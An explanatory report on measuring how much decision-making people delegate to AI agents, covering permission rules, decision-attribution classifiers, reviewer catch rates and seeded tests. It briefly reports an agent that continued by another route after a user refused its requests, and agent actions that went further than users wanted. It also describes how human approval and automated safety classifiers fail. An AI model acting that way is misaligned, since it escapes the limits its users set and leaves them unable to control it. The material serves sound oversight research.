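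Many of these rules allow more than they appear to. Only 5% of users allowed every shell command outright, but another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files, send emails or move money, so in practice these rules permit almost anything. A log that recorded only the number of rules would not distinguish permission to run Python from permission to list the files in a folder.

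A product's name reveals little about its permissions. The AI Agent Index, an outside catalogue, places Claude Code anywhere from level 1 to level 4 for autonomy, depending on the mode. More generally, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as something that developers choose, separately from how capable the agent is.

An instruction is also different from a permission. Many teams write rules for Claude Code in a text file that the model reads at startup. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes standards written there as a documented intention, and uses the word "control" only for settings that administrators enforce. If the claims desk tells its agent in writing never to pay more than $300, but the payment software accepts any amount, the agent can still pay more.

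*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found that only 31 of 6,145 public configuration files for coding agents declared any permission limits, though its software may have missed some. Companies may also keep their limits in private settings. The paper also found that 58% of the files had never changed after their first version, so a file that was accurate when written may describe how a team used to work.

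One can also inspect the code that runs the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose scoring this code, without running it, for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under. At the claims desk, inspecting the code could show whether a claim can go from proposal to payment without a handler's click, but not how often that happens.

Permissions can widen without anyone deciding to widen them. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in with its user. In one test, a simulated user approved 95% of requests. The system inferred that the user wanted fewer check-ins and stopped requesting approval for low-risk plans, though it still requested approval for security-sensitive changes. If a real user approved 95% of requests because they had stopped reading them, the system would reduce oversight further.

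A vendor can also change the default. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several Anthropic plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action, and manual prompts return only after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic argues that this is safer, citing among other things an experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Software now gives approvals that people used to give, often because users left the default in place. A record of permissions should therefore state whether the user, the employer or the vendor chose each setting.

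### Instruction files as evidence of delegation

The public instruction files that Lee and colleagues studied offer a wider view of what people plan to hand over. They compared the files with 17,951 descriptions of job tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and calculated how similar the wording was:

task score = average similarity between the task and all the files

occupation score = average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance

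Computer programmers scored highest and oral surgeons lowest. Across occupations, the scores correlated at 0.562 with a measure of what AI could learn to do, but only at 0.256 with a measure of how much people were using Claude. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that writing such a file takes effort, so people do it only where they expect the agent to do the work reliably. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, the scores fell as wages rose. The data cannot show whether this is because the work is hard to specify in advance or because the people who do it prefer to keep it.

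The index is best read as evidence of where early adopters are trying to automate tasks. People who publish agent instruction files are unusually technical, and a published file may never have been run. Matching files to tasks by similar wording is also imprecise, because one file about checking documents raises the score of every occupation with similarly worded tasks. Within one company, the dates of changes to instruction files would be more useful, since they show when somebody gave an agent a new kind of work.

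### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also return a decision to a person by asking a question. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A falling rate of questions might seem to show that decisions are moving to the agent.

A simple count of an agent's questions does not work because the questions differ too much. According to Anthropic, 35% of Claude's stops offered the user a choice between approaches, which returns a planning decision to a person. Another 11% asked for approval. But 12% asked for a password or other access, and 21% were for gathering diagnostic information or test results. Analysts must also separate the agent's own questions from prompts that the software produces automatically. *Hedwig* excludes the automatic prompts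 from its tests because they appear whatever the user's instructions say.

Whether agents ask at the right moments is also doubtful. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The model could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up a downloads folder. The agent is about to move an image to the trash in one version and to delete it permanently in the other.

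Every model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the user had not asked for the action. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. These estimates are rough because about half of the pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

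The models then had to carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools, and all ten asked the user less often than they had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 4.2% of cases, down from 47.5%. The cause is unknown because the two tests differed in several ways, including that the second never mentioned permission. But an insurer should not assume that an agent will consult its users as often as it says it would.

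Models did much better with clear rules. Three models that received a written policy on when to ask applied it with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, and their few mistakes were unnecessary questions. The cases were short and artificial, but the results suggest a better way to use pauses as a signal. If the claims desk tells its agent to ask before every rejection, every rejection should follow a question and an answer, and the insurer can count any missing question as a breach. A general fall in questions is less clear evidence, because it might only mean that customers are sending clearer photographs.

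### Which calls deserve an alert

Suppose the agent at the claims desk handles 2,000 claims a month, makes 20 tool calls on each, and has standing permission to pay straightforward claims up to $300. Nobody can review 40,000 calls. Most are look-ups, and an alert for each payment would swamp the staff with payments that the insurer has already agreed to. Four kinds of call deserve an alert:

- a rejection, a reduced payment or a fraud marker without a handler's recorded approval;
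- a payment above $300 without such approval, a second payment on the same claim, or a payment to an account that does not belong to the customer;
- a change to the agent's permissions, payment limit or instructions, whoever makes it;
- any use of a general-purpose tool, such as a browser or a shell, to change something in the claims system.

Fraud markers belong on the list even though the insurer can reverse them, because customers can't object to a marker they don't know about. General-purpose tools belong there because their logs may not show what the agent did. Permission changes belong there because a single change, such as an addition to Cigna's list, can determine the outcome of thousands of later claims. Run length is better left off, though an unusually long run may be worth investigating as a technical fault.

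Payments within the limit need a monthly count instead of an alert. If the agent settles 1,000 of the 2,000 claims under its standing permission, the insurer has openly delegated half of its claims and can report that figure without guessing what anyone was thinking. The other 1,000 are harder to interpret, because the log will show a handler's approval wherever the rules require one, and no alert will go off if the handler approved a claim without opening the file.

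## Using a model to judge who made each decision

The text of a session often shows more about who decided than a recorded approval does, because people tell an AI system what they want, argue with its suggestions and sometimes ask it to choose for them. In decision attribution, a language model reads this text, lists the decisions it finds and assigns each one to the person or the AI.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applied the method to Claude Code. The procedure has four steps:

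1. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a session and lists every meaningful decision.
2. It sorts the decisions into planning and execution. Planning covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution covers matters such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.
3. It assigns each decision to the user or to Claude.
4. Each session then gets two numbers, the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

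### The result for 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic applied this method to about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, excluding automated use. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

The planning and execution shares need to stay separate because a combined figure would fall whenever the work involved more technical detail, even if people kept just as much control over what to build. A user with these average shares makes 45% of all decisions in a session with equal numbers of planning and execution decisions, but 28% in a session with five times as many execution decisions as planning decisions.

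An average of 70% could also mean either that every user makes 70% of the planning decisions, or that people make all of them in seven sessions out of ten and none in the other three. The second pattern would be much more worrying. Anthropic plotted how the shares were spread across sessions, and a company that copies the method should track the proportion of sessions in which the AI does most of the planning. The main report gives one average for the whole seven months, so it doesn't show whether people's share was changing.

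Anthropic compared these shares with how much Claude did after each prompt. Claude took about 16 actions per turn where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. This is some evidence that the classifier detects a real difference, but its input also included the actions, and a long run of them may have biased it toward attributing decisions to Claude.

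The number of actions Claude takes per prompt would be a poor substitute for the classifier, because it also rises with the user's expertise. Claude took about five actions per prompt in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. Decision attribution can in principle distinguish an expert's precise instruction from a vague one that leaves the planning to Claude, even if both lead to many actions.

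### How the list of decisions changes the score

Suppose the manager of the imaginary claims desk asks a coding agent for a program that picks out food claims the insurer can pay without a handler. She sets a limit of $300, requires a receipt and asks for the results in a spreadsheet. The agent writes the program in Python, names the spreadsheet's columns and chooses software to read the photographed receipts. If a photograph is too blurred to read, the program treats the receipt as missing. The agent tries the program on 50 old claims, reports that the program works, and then stops. The manager accepts the program.

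A reader might list nine decisions:

| Decision | Type | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Build a program that picks out claims | Planning | User |
| Set the limit at $300 | Planning | User |
| Require a receipt | Planning | User |
| Treat a blurred receipt as missing | Planning | AI |
| Put the results in a spreadsheet | Execution | User |
| Write the program in Python | Execution | AI |
| Choose the software that reads receipts | Execution | AI |
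| Name the columns | Execution | AI |
| Test the program on 50 old claims | Execution | AI |

The manager made three of the four planning decisions and one of the five execution decisions, which is close to Anthropic's averages. But another careful reader could disagree with the list in several places, and each disagreement changes the score. Here the changes accumulate from row to row:

| Change to the list | User's planning share | User's execution share |
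|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| The limit and the receipt rule count as one decision | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| The test counts as planning, because it settled when the work was done | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| The list includes the choice not to ask customers for a clearer photograph | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

The session is the same in every row, yet the manager's planning share falls from 75% to 40%. The last row is the hardest to deal with because nobody in the session mentioned asking for a clearer photograph. A model that looks for decisions in the text will probably miss this choice, even though it may be the most important one in the program for customers with blurred receipts.

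An organisation can't list everything that people and software fail to do, but it can write a fixed checklist of decisions for a particular kind of work. For any program that sorts claims, the model could check who decided which claims qualify, what evidence customers must send, what happens when that evidence is unclear and how much testing is enough. The checklist would miss new kinds of decision, but it would make scores comparable from month to month.

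### How accurate the classifier is

Anthropic's main report gives no separate accuracy figure for decision attribution and leaves detailed validation results to an appendix. It says that its classifiers in general track independent telemetry in the expected directions and agree with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions". A majority could be 51% or 95%, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake.

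The report gives a higher figure for a different classifier, which sorts sessions by the kind of work they involve. Automatic records showed changed code in more than 90% of the sessions that this classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. Software keeps no comparable record of who made a decision, so this check can't be used to assess the 70% and 20% figures.

People could label sessions by hand, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. This is a serious obstacle to checking a whole session at once, but less so for a single decision. A company could show two people the passages around one decision and ask them who made it. It could test the other steps separately by checking whether two people list the same decisions in a short session and whether they sort a given list of decisions the same way.

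Each step needs its own test because errors compound across steps. If a model finds 80% of the decisions, sorts 90% of those correctly and assigns 90% of the correctly sorted ones to the right party, it gets all three steps right for about 65% of decisions (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Even errors that favour neither side distort the result. If the model assigns a fixed proportion of decisions to the wrong party, whichever party that is, then

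measured share = true share × (1 − error rate) + (1 − true share) × error rate

If the judging model mislabelled 15% of decisions at random (an invented figure), a measured planning share of 70% would mean a true share of about 79%, and a measured execution share of 20% would mean a true share of about 7%. Random errors pull both figures towards 50%. They also make changes look smaller, so a true fall of ten percentage points would show up as seven. A more accurate judge would therefore change the measured shares even if users behaved the same way, which is why it is useful to keep a sample of old sessions and rescore it whenever the judging model changes.

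Errors may also favour one side, particularly if the model has to answer when the text doesn't settle who made the decision. Anthropic analyses conversations with Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), a tool that doesn't let anyone read them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question put to the tool requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will give one even when the conversation offers little to go on, and recommends an explicit "n/a" option. Decision attribution, as Anthropic describes it, assigns every decision to Claude or to the user, with no category for joint or unclear decisions.

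According to the same appendix, the tool's published accuracy figures come from questions about the topic of a conversation. They are not evidence that the tool accurately judges how the model behaved, because identifying that a session is about insurance is much easier than working out who proposed the receipt rule.

### A single score for autonomy

Anthropic's Economic Index uses a simpler measure, the 1-to-5 autonomy score that Anthropic found rises with token counts. In January, Anthropic (2026) described it as one of several basic measures obtained by asking Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts. A higher score means the user gave Claude more autonomy. Claude scores the conversation as a whole, so nobody has to agree on a list of decisions first.

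That makes the score easy to produce for many kinds of conversation, but hard to interpret. A user who sets every goal and leaves all the technical choices to Claude might get a 3, and so might a user who discusses every choice with Claude and settles half of them. Averages are also ambiguous. In 1,000 conversations, the average rises from 3.0 to 3.2 if 200 of them go from 3 to 4, or if 100 go from 3 to 5. The first change might reflect slightly looser instructions, while the second could mean that users had stopped directing the work in one conversation in ten. An organisation that uses the score should publish how many conversations fall at each level and look at examples from the top level.

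### Grave and trivial decisions

Decision attribution, as described so far, gives each decision equal weight. At the claims desk, a manager might choose the program's name, the colour of its warnings and seven other small features, and leave only the treatment of blurred receipts to the agent. She would have made 90% of the planning decisions. If the desk handles 2,000 claims a month and one in ten has a blurred receipt, the agent's one decision would affect 200 customers a month.

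Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, offer a way to sort work by its stakes. Their team at Stanford studied 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service, in April and May 2026. For each conversation, a model considered whether errors would be reversible, who would see the result and how much financial, legal or other harm could follow. It then chose one of four tiers:

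- ephemeral, for private and fully reversible tasks (20% of conversations);
- operational, for internal tasks with moderate stakes (24%);
- consequential, for tasks that affect outsiders, are difficult to undo or could be costly internally (44%);
- high-stakes, for irreversible tasks or those with major public, financial or legal effects (12%).

The top two tiers make up 56% of the conversations that involved an actionable task. This excludes the 34% of conversations with no such task, so the top two tiers account for about 37% of the total, although Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) summarises the 56% as over half of Claude conversations. People can also bring a consequential task to an AI without letting it decide. Someone who asks Claude to explain a clause in a contract may still decide alone whether to sign.

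Shao and colleagues therefore also rated who led the work, on a five-level scale from AI acting alone to complete human control. In 72% of conversations the person led and the AI assisted, and in 18.2% the AI worked alone or with minimal human input. AI-led work was most common for slide decks (58.7%), converting documents (53.3%) and spreadsheets (42.9%), where mistakes are usually easy to correct. People also seemed to take more care when the stakes were higher. Conversations grew from 6.5 turns in the lowest-stakes tier to 12.4 in the highest, while the share in which people mainly used the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. The true share of unchanged output may be lower, since people can edit a document after the chat ends.

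These results suggest that people keep more control where mistakes matter more, but the model's ratings had little testing. For each question, the researchers labelled ten public conversations by hand. The model agreed with their labels 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote its instructions until it agreed on all ten. Because the instructions were tuned on those same examples, the perfect score is weak evidence that the model would rate new conversations accurately. Even on ten new conversations, a model that is right 75% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts. The examples also came from WildChat, a public collection with more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, according to Anthropic. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

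An insurer could apply the four tiers to individual decisions and report each tier separately. If the manager makes 95% of the ephemeral decisions and 40% of the high-stakes ones, the insurer should publish both figures, because the second is the one customers have reason to care about. A single total weighted by stakes would depend on how many spreadsheet choices someone judged equal to one wrongful refusal.

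### When the AI writes the options

Suppose the agent at the claims desk had asked the manager whether to treat the blurred receipts as missing or leave those claims out of the program, and had recommended the first option. If she agreed, a classifier would probably assign the decision to her, and her planning share would rise from 75% to 100%. But the program would be the same, and she would not have learned that it could ask customers for a clearer photograph instead.

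Such cases are probably common. In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, about a third of the times Claude stopped by itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches. The manager might still have made a real choice. She may have known about the third option and dismissed it, or had good reason to think the first was best, and it would be odd to credit the agent with every decision it advised on. The record would be more informative if it listed who raised the matter, who supplied the options and who chose, instead of naming one party. In the first version of the session the agent did all three, while in the second it raised the matter and supplied the options, and the manager chose.

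Transcripts alone cannot show how much a recommendation influenced the choice, but an experiment could. Where two options are about equally good, a company could vary at random which one the AI recommends:

effect of the recommendation = share who choose option A when the AI recommends A − share who choose A when it recommends B

If 90% of users choose A in the first case and 10% in the second, the effect is 80 percentage points. Assuming nobody chooses an option because the AI advised against it, the recommendation would have determined the choice in about eight cases out of ten. Decision attribution would have assigned nearly all of these decisions to the users.

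### Value judgements and personal choices

Outside work, people also ask AI systems whether to leave a partner or who was right in a quarrel. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such requests in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic at the time. The team rated each relevant conversation from none to severe for three kinds of risk:

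- reality distortion, where the AI could lead a user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that a government is plotting against them;
- value judgement distortion, where the user hands moral judgements to the AI;
- action distortion, where the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a partner.

The second and third are the closest to delegated decisions. Action distortion is moderate when a user regularly leaves significant but isolated decisions to Claude, and severe when a user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. In one group of conversations, people asked what to say at each step, accepted complete scripts for messages and job applications, and came back for the next instruction. The moderate and severe cases were most often about personal relationships, followed by careers.

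Severe reality distortion appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, and severe cases of the other two types each appeared in 0.01% to 0.1%. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software, so a study of coding agents would miss most of this behaviour.

These rates measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues consider someone actually disempowered if they have come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically theirs or act against their own values. A person can hand over a decision without any of this happening. For example, they might ask Claude to write a difficult message, read it, find that it expresses what they feel and send it. The researchers counted harm as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user sending a message Claude had drafted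 and then writing that it "wasn't me".

They found signs of actual harm from distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600, and from distorted beliefs in 0.048%, but none from distorted value judgements. All three figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message a week later may never tell Claude, and someone who has adopted the AI's moral views may see nothing to regret. To get a better estimate, a company would have to ask users some time later.

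The team checked its classifier against human labels, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human one. This is a lenient measure, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. An earlier screening step also missed a little over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The differences between subjects are large enough that errors of this kind wouldn't erase them, but the exact rates may be inaccurate.

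Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. They used interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time. Moderate and severe risk became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the high-risk subjects, so a move towards those subjects cannot explain all of the increase. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and they may have changed over the year. If Claude made fewer simple errors, fewer people would have complained about them, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample. The data are consistent with people handing over more personal decisions, but they don't show that this happened.

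Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They rated conversations with signs of actual harm from distorted actions much lower. User satisfaction would therefore be a poor check on whether people are handing over decisions they will later wish they had kept.

### Claude as the judge of Claude

In all these studies of Claude's users, Claude also judged who made each decision. A model may judge transcripts of its own family's work differently from those of other models, for instance by treating a suggestion from Claude as a minor detail. Anthropic also chooses what to ask and what to publish, and it has a commercial interest in finding that people remain in charge. These concerns don't prove that the 70% is too high, but they are reasons for someone other than Anthropic to run the same test.

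The Stanford study addresses part of the second problem. Shao and colleagues chose their own questions, and Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and material that might help people break its rules. But Claude still answered the questions, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups, so they could not read a conversation to check a rating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations under the same programme, but it is studying how much time coding agents save.

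Public sessions allow a stricter check because anyone can read them. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with several companies' coding agents from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. The records also show whether a person or an agent wrote each line of code that the programmer kept. Models labelled these sessions too, but the researchers first compared several models' labels with those of human experts and used the best model for each task.

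One label, "vague requester", describes users who underspecify a task and leave decisions to the agent. Another, "expert nitpicker", describes users who keep a stable goal and correct the agent's work in detail. In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the programmer kept. Expert nitpickers were the largest group in those sessions, at 36.7%, although a measure based on who wrote the code would have classed the agent as the decision-maker in all of them. Across the whole collection, users objected to the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

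This fits Anthropic's finding that people leave most of the execution to the agent and keep most of the planning, but it doesn't reproduce the 70% and 20% figures. The labels apply to whole sessions, and a user can correct an agent carefully but overlook the one choice that matters. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. Programmers who publish their logs are early adopters, and they may behave differently when they know others can read those logs.

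Less evidence is available for other products. Anthropic cites work by Sarkar (2026) on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, but its own figures exclude Claude Code sessions in other companies' editors. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collects 20,574 public sessions from 1,639 projects, including 14,789 that programmers had exported with the tool SpecStory. The sessions come from code editors and command lines and contain the users' prompts, the agents' replies and the tool calls, which are the data needed to attribute decisions.

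Anthropic has published the exact wording of its classifiers, so an outside group could run the decision classifier on these sessions with models from several companies and have people check a sample of the results. About 69% of the SWE-chat data comes from Claude Code, so the comparison would be fairly direct. If Claude estimated the users' share of planning decisions at 70% and another company's model estimated it at 50% for the same sessions, a year-to-year change of a few percentage points could not be treated as a shift in who decides.

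## Telling real human review from routine approval

Many organisations rely on a person to check each of an AI's proposals before it takes effect. Decision attribution can't assess that person's work, because a reviewer who only clicks "approve" leaves no text for a model to read. The log shows what share of proposals the reviewer accepts (the approval rate), but not what share of wrong or dangerous proposals the reviewer stops (the catch rate). A reviewer with a high approval rate may have any catch rate.

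### One rejection rate, many explanations

Suppose that the AI at the imaginary claims desk recommends an outcome on 10,000 claims and the handlers reject 300 of its proposals. (Here a handler rejects a proposal, not a claim. Rejecting a proposal may mean paying a customer whom the AI wanted to refuse.) Three unknowns determine the rejection rate:

rejection rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the catch rate and f is the share of good proposals that the handlers reject. The desk knows only that the total is 3%, and very different desks would produce it:

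| AI's error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | Good proposals rejected (f) | Rejections | Wrong proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 300 | 0 |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | 300 | 1,700 |
| 20% | 3% | 3% | 300 | 1,940 |
| 1% | 100% | about 2% | 300 | 0 |

The approval log would be the same in all four rows. In the first, the handlers make no mistakes, and in the second they miss 17 of every 20 wrong proposals. In the third, they reject 3% of proposals at random without reading any. In the fourth, the AI is nearly always right, and the handlers catch its few mistakes but also overrule it on 200 claims where it was correct.

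Trends in the rejection rate are just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 12% to 3% over a year, the AI's error rate may have fallen from 20% to 5% while the handlers kept catching 60% of its mistakes. Or the error rate may have stayed at 20% while the share of mistakes the handlers caught fell from 60% to 15%. At the start of the year, the handlers approved 800 wrong proposals in every 10,000 they reviewed. By the end, they approve 200 in the first case and 1,700 in the second.

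Looking at the quality of the final decisions doesn't settle the matter either. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, uses the term "masking" for what happens when people judge an AI by results that reviewers have already corrected:

share correct after review = share correct before review + (share wrong before review × catch rate)

If 90% of final decisions are correct, the AI may have been right 80% of the time with reviewers who caught half its errors, or right 60% of the time with reviewers who caught three quarters. Azevedo's evidence is theory and simulation, so it doesn't show how often this masking misleads real organisations. By the same formula, a weak reviewer adds little. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the reviewer catches 15% of its errors, checking every claim raises accuracy only to 83%.

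The desk can tell real review from routine approval by looking at rejections and final errors together. If handlers never reject good proposals, the AI's error rate is the share of proposals they rejected plus the share that were wrong but approved. To estimate the share wrongly approved, the desk can ask an experienced handler to decide a random sample of the approved claims again, without seeing what the AI proposed. In a sample of 500, that handler should find about 88 wrong decisions if the second row of the table is true, and none if the first is.

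Appeals are a poor substitute for such a sample. Customers don't appeal when they receive too much money, and many don't even when they receive too little. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a denial from its automated system.

A fresh review works less well when errors are rare. If one approved claim in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 500 will more often than not contain no errors.

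### Permission prompts, plans and 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Prompt rejections therefore fell from 7% to 3%, perhaps because the agent now requests fewer objectionable actions, users read less carefully, or different people use the product.

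Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate is weak evidence for either explanation. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous command has a rejection rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than a user who catches none. Nearly all of the 3% that users reject would then be commands they didn't want for some other reason.

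The difference between prompts and plans is more informative, but it doesn't prove that people read plans and ignore prompts. There are usually several reasonable ways to do a job, so a user has more to disagree with in a plan. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for changes. A plan also gives them more information to base a decision on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format.

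Even a careful reviewer may learn little from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The command looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyses. A low catch rate may therefore result from uninformative prompts rather than careless reviewers.

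Rejecting a request doesn't always stop the agent. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several requests and then saw the agent carry on by another route. The log would record several refusals, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit they had tried to set.

Anthropic also directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50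 or more prompts.

The automated classifier that Anthropic offers as an alternative to prompts blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that the classifier would have let through, so together they would have stopped 943.

With this many testers, chance alone could move the catch rate between about 12% and 16%. It is less clear whether the rate applies to people doing their own work. Their rate could be higher, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and some may have wanted to finish quickly and collect their pay. It could also be lower, because people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and because the command was clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look reasonable.

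Anthropic attributes the decline over a session to the session's length, which fits other researchers' findings on repeated warnings. But it doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mainly those who clicked fastest, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

A more basic gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected, or how many the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. These figures matter because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a 100% catch rate. The earlier article gives both error rates for the classifier, but on different data. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user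 wanted. Those 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any mistake that nobody noticed.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment to support its decision to let the classifier replace most prompts by default, and it reports that business customers who adopted this mode submit about 25% more code changes. In an earlier article, Anthropic was more cautious and conceded that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the argument about tired reviewers convinced him, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the same article's claim that the new mode defeats attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

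A survey offers some evidence about people working on their own projects. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, the share was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The actions included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords.

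An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that people who carefully review an agent's output also read its permission requests. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were a partial exception, because they were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without reviewing them. These findings are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Few employers could check the answers against records, because only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did.

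### Seeded tests

Anthropic's experiment was a seeded test, in which a known bad proposal goes harmlessly into a reviewer's queue. Airports use the same method when software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray scan of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. The claims desk could test its own handlers in their ordinary work:

1. An experienced handler writes proposals that are definitely wrong, such as a refusal for a lack of receipts on a claim that includes one.
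2. Software places them at random among the real proposals, using fictional customers and a hidden label.
3. When a handler approves or rejects one, the software intercepts the result before any money or letter goes out, and tells the handler that it was a test.
4. The desk divides the number of seeds that handlers stopped by the number they received, which gives the catch rate.

The desk can then work backwards to the AI's error rate:

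e = (rejection rate − f) / (c − f)

The desk can estimate f by adding proposals that are known to be right. If handlers reject none of those and stop 15 of 100 bad ones, a rejection rate of 3% means that the AI's error rate is 20%, which puts the desk in the second row of the table. The formula divides by zero if c and f are equal, as they are when handlers reject at random. Their rejections then contain no information about the AI's mistakes.

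A hundred seeds give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If handlers stop 15, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 23%, which puts the AI's error rate between about 13% and 32%. To know the catch rate to within three percentage points, the desk would need about 540 seeds. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 45 hours of handlers' time, plus the time needed to write convincing cases and keep them out of the payment system.

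Using more seeds per month gives faster results but may change the behaviour that the desk wants to measure. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images made to resemble baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. A desk that seeds heavily could therefore measure a higher catch rate than its handlers achieve on an ordinary day. But at one seed per hundred claims, a desk with 2,000 claims a month would need more than two years to collect 540 results. One seed in twenty would take about five months and is probably a better choice for a desk of that size.

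The catch rate also depends on what the seeds contain. A $25,000 payment for a freezer of food is much easier to spot than a refusal based on a misread policy clause. Past mistakes with the names and amounts changed make more realistic seeds than invented ones, and the desk should report a separate catch rate for each type. However, seeds made from past mistakes can only include mistakes that somebody noticed.

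Reviewers may resent secret tests, so it is fairer to tell them that tests happen but not when. Managers should also avoid judging individuals by the results. If a handler stops three seeds out of five, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 88%. Handlers who fear a bad score can protect themselves by rejecting more of everything, which is another reason to measure how many good proposals they reject.

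### Review time and the Cigna case

Review time is much easier to measure than the catch rate, because many systems already record when a proposal appeared and when somebody approved it. In the best-known example, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 denials. That is about 100 hours in total.

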